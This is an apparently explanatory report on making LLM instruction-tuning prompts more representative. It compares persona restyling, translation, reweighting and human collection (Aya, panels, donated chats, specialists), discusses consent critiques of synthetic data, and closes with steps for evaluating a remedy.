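A judge model rated 96.6% of the rewritten messages as preserving the user's intent and 67.1% as adopting the persona's style. Both rates varied by language. With the better of the two rewriting models, 75% of English messages passed both checks, compared with 48% of Arabic ones. So restyling worked less well for some of the languages in which English-centred datasets are weakest.

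The intent figure also comes from a lenient test. Under a stricter one, only 74.0% of messages made exactly the same request, while 18.5% added something. For example, one seed asked for situations that call for quick decisions, and the version rewritten for an asylum policy adviser persona asked about asylum cases. Such additions introduce new subjects, but they reflect the model's assumptions about what an asylum adviser would mention, and the researchers had instructed the rewriter not to add them.

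### More varied wording, the same needs

Restyling made synthetic prompts look much more like real ones in some respects.

| First messages | Start in lower case | Lack final punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic seeds | 0.5% | 3% |
| After restyling | 43% | 47% |
| Real WildChat users | 27% | 55% |

The rewritten prompts used lower case more than real messages did, and they contained greetings, slang and emoji several times more often. Yet when the main judge model compared 182 real WildChat messages with their restyled versions, it picked the restyled version as more human 67.6% of the time and the real one 17.6%. Doan and colleagues sensibly interpret this as a preference for casual typing. A developer who used such a judge to select realistic prompts could end up with prompts that exaggerate how casually people write.

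Restyling also helps less when the seeds are real. Variation in writing style within each set, measured as the average distance between messages, was 0.274 for the Nemotron seeds before restyling and 0.744 afterwards. UltraChat's score also increased, from 0.567 to 0.801. For WildChat it fell from 0.857 to 0.737, because one rewriting model had partly replaced many people's writing styles with its own.

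The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations to see how the data affects the model.

| Training conversations | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Original prompts, new responses | 61.3% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Restyled prompts, original responses | 63.1% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
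| Restyled prompts, responses written for them | 64.4% | 69.7% | 67.0% |

Restyled prompts alone made the model worse at following instructions. They helped only when paired with responses written for them, so the gain can't be credited to the prompts. On new WildChat prompts, two other judge models chose the fully restyled version over the original in about 55% to 57% of comparisons, after an adjustment for length.

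For people whose writing is missing from training data, it matters more whether the model copes better with messy prompts, and it didn't. When the researchers added typing errors, removed punctuation and shortened benchmark prompts, none of the four versions measurably changed how much accuracy the model lost. The model trained on restyled conversations did imitate its users more, though someone who types badly because English is their third language would probably rather have a correct answer. The correlation between a user's emoji and the model's was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on the original data.

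The multilingual conversations look more useful. Training on them instead of plainly translated prompts raised a multilingual instruction-following score from 59.7% to 67.0%. But this was a single training run, and on real prompts neither judge clearly preferred the result once reply length was taken into account.

Even perfect restyling would not add needs that are missing from the original prompts. One English seed prompt is a question about how an earthquake affected the people of Nepal. The version rewritten for a 66-year-old supermarket cashier in Zurich opens with "Grüezi!" and ends with emoji. A count by age and country would now include an older Swiss woman, but the dataset would contain no new information about what such women ask.

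Translation has the same limit, although it can be a reasonable start for a language with little text of its own. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combines machine-translated instructions with material from native sources, because native Wolof text is scarce online. Two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences for meaning and for the quality of the Wolof. The paper states that translations don't replace native text. Its translated sources include Alpaca and Dolly, so some of the Wolof prompts were originally generated by an OpenAI model or written by Databricks employees.

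### Deciding whose prompts to collect

Of the three remedies, only collecting new prompts can reveal a need nobody had thought of. It also costs the most, so it helps to know in advance which groups would benefit.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text classifiers on 11 mixtures of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on no images from that source. Groups that were scarce in the earlier training data, or on which the model initially did badly, didn't reliably gain more from extra examples.

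How differently the model represented the two groups internally before fine-tuning did help predict the gain. A developer could measure this difference with a few hundred prompts before paying for thousands. However, the method may miss disagreements about values. Two groups can ask "Should my father move in with us?" in the same words and want different answers, and a model would represent those prompts identically.

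If a group does need its own examples, its share of the population may be too low a target. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as falling with a power $p$ of the number of its examples. If the groups are otherwise alike, the lowest average error comes from giving each group a training share proportional to

$$(\text{population share})^{1/(1+p)}$$

With $p=0.5$, a group that makes up 20% of the population should supply about 28% of the examples, a coverage ratio of 1.4. Its share of the examples is larger because the first examples from a small group improve the model more than the last ones from a large group. Rolf and colleagues also showed that a small initial sample can guide how many more examples to collect from each group.

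### What Aya's volunteers contributed

Aya is the best-known attempt to collect prompts by language. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which 2,997 people from 119 countries registered to write and edit examples. The project produced 204,114 prompt-response pairs in 65 languages. Contributors earned points and places on a leaderboard.

Practical choices affected who took part. The site first required an account on Discord, which is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers added a Google login. They also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. They hadn't planned to include Wolof, but its speakers contributed enough to get it into the final dataset. A developer who had generated prompts from the original list of languages would have left it out.

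Aya's contributors were more balanced by sex than OpenAssistant's, but 68.1% were still men, and more than two thirds were aged 18 to 35. The number of people per language varied far more than the number of languages suggests:

- Malagasy has 14,597 examples, the most of any language, while Kurdish has 79.
- The median language had 15 contributors.
- In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything.
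- In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did.

A coverage ratio for Zulu would therefore measure how much one volunteer wrote. If that person never wrote about football or school fees, reweighting could not add those subjects.

The task format also limited what people asked, because contributors wrote the response as well as the prompt and so had little reason to ask anything they couldn't answer. The organisers encouraged examples about local culture, literature and history, and the published samples include what nasi lemak is, who wrote the book *La Sagouine* and how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival. These examples are useful for filling gaps in a model's knowledge of particular places, but a Malaysian using a chatbot is unlikely to need to ask what nasi lemak is.

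### Panels, donations and specialists

Other ways of collecting prompts attract different people and record different requests.

| Method | Payment | Consent | Good at capturing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited panel, as in PRISM (1,500 people) | Paid for the session | Before writing | Subjects the developer asks about, including value conflicts | People who don't join panels, and needs that arise only in real life |
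| Native-speaker volunteers, as in Aya (2,997 registered) | Points and recognition | Before writing | Languages and local knowledge | People without spare time or a reason to volunteer |
| Donated chat histories, as in the four-country study (1,252 people) | Roughly the local minimum wage | After writing, with a chance to look first | What people really asked | Non-users, and people with something to hide |
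| Paid specialists | Professional rates | From the specialist, but not from clients | Rare or high-stakes problems | People who never reach a specialist |

Finding people to write prompts may cost more than the writing itself. In the earlier example, group B needed 225 more prompts. At $1.30 each, the price that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human preference example, they would cost about $290. But if the group makes up 1% of a panel and each person writes at most five prompts, the developer needs 45 people and may have to screen about 4,500 to find them. The developer could ask fewer people for more prompts each, but that would repeat the problem with Aya's smaller languages.

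Donation suits a developer who doesn't know what is missing, but it can't reach people who don't use chatbots yet. A panel can include them, and the developer can ask them what they last needed help with, as the Warsaw researchers asked students.

Specialists can describe problems that few people would volunteer. An immigration adviser knows which letters confuse clients, and a midwife knows what new parents are embarrassed to ask. They could write prompts based on these experiences without copying any client's case, though the wording would be the specialists' rather than the clients'.

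Paying specialists doesn't automatically improve the prompts. In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (2026), a LessWrong post, testingthewaters suggests paying scholars and moralists from different traditions to explain how they would approach hard questions. This could make a model's moral reasoning more varied. But the scholars would mostly write responses, and whoever picked the questions would still decide which conflicts the model is trained on. Asking each scholar what people in their community come to them about would fill more of the gap in the prompts.

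### Synthetic diversity without consent

Some critics object to synthetic diversity even if it produces a good model. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn of "diversity-washing", or answering a fair criticism of a dataset only superficially. Their clearest example is a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 synthetic faces, all derived from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of those people were Black men, and several other groups had fewer. The software could vary hair, expression and clothing, but every synthetic Black man's face started from one of those 30. A million personas writing about a few hundred needs would have the same weakness.

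Whitney and Norman are also concerned about consent. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models trained on data they collected deceptively. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data makes this kind of enforcement harder, because it obscures whose data a model came from. PersonaFactory's developers published the sources of their seeds, and WildChat's users had agreed to publication. Even so, pattern-matching software found possible personal details in 12.2% of a sample of WildChat seeds and 11.3% of their rewritten versions. If a user later wanted a conversation withdrawn, someone would have to trace it through every dataset built on it.

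*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals, including three commercial products, for replacing human participants with models. Fourteen proposals cited speed as a reason, eight cited cost, and eight cited the chance to add demographic diversity. The paper accepts that better models might fix many inaccuracies, but its deeper objection is that a simulated participant has no power. A real person can refuse to take part, withdraw their data, complain or report misconduct, and a developer who simulates that person faces none of this. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that models can complement people in behavioural research but not replace them.

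One objection to collecting new prompts is that it burdens the same communities. Six of the 16 proposals mention protecting participants from harm, for example by not paying people to provoke a model into writing abuse. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical objections do not refute this argument. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject groups to surveillance or bypass their consent, and Whitney and Norman acknowledge that it can make vulnerable people more visible to those who would harm them. The prompts that a dataset most lacks may be about immigration status, abortion or debt. If a language has only one contributor, anyone who can identify that person knows who wrote every prompt in it.

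Collecting prompts from people doesn't guarantee them influence either. Aya's volunteers chose what to write, but someone whose WildChat message ends up in a training set has no say over the model. Whitney and Norman cite critics who regard some participation as unrecognised labour.

Much of the disagreement comes from combining two aims, which are making a model that works well for Tamil speakers and giving them a say in how it behaves. Synthetic prompts are acceptable for the first aim whenever Tamil speakers find that the model works well. The second aim requires asking them, whatever the test results are. A developer who uses synthetic prompts for the first aim shouldn't describe them as achieving the second.

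Developers can ask people what they need without collecting their private messages. A developer could pay people from a group to list the kinds of help they need, have a model write prompts for each kind, and let the same people reject prompts that are wrong or intrusive. Those people could also exclude some subjects. Agnew and colleagues similarly suggest that, before replacing communities, developers ask them whether they want to give up their role.

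### Matching the remedy to the gap

The right remedy depends on how many different people's requests are already in the data, as well as on how many prompts there are.

| What the audit finds | First remedy to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many people from the group, but too small a share | Reweighting | Effective sample size, and results for every group |
| The right needs in uniform wording | Restyling | Whether the request is unchanged, and whether typing habits match real ones |
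| Hardly any data in a language | Translation with native review, then collection | Requests that speakers wrote themselves |
| A need is absent, or comes from a few people | Collection, by donation if the group already uses chatbots | Number of contributors, and the share from the most active one |
| Few value conflicts | A panel with instructions to raise them | Several people's judgements of each prompt |
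| Needs too private to collect directly | Prompts written from categories that the group supplies | The group's own review |

A company that already holds a large log of user queries but can't let anyone read it may want to try private synthesis before collecting new prompts. Real posts can make personas more varied, but they don't reveal what people ask in private.

To find out whether a remedy worked, a developer can follow these steps:

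1. Set aside human prompts from the reference population before changing anything. Divide them by person, so that nobody's messages are in both the training data and the test.
2. Keep those prompts out of the seeds as well. More than 700,000 PersonaFactory conversations began as WildChat logs, so a test on the same logs could reward a model for having seen a restyled copy.
3. Train one model with the remedy and one without it, changing only the prompts, and have members of the group compare the two models' answers to the held-out prompts.
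4. Repeat the comparison for the other groups, in case the remedy moved the harm to them.

The developer needs about 200 independent choices from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group prefers the new model 60% of the time. Group B has only 20 prompts. If the developer used all of them for testing and the new model won 12 times, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and there would be no prompts left to reweight. So although reweighting needs no new human input, the developer would have to collect some from Group B to tell whether it helped.
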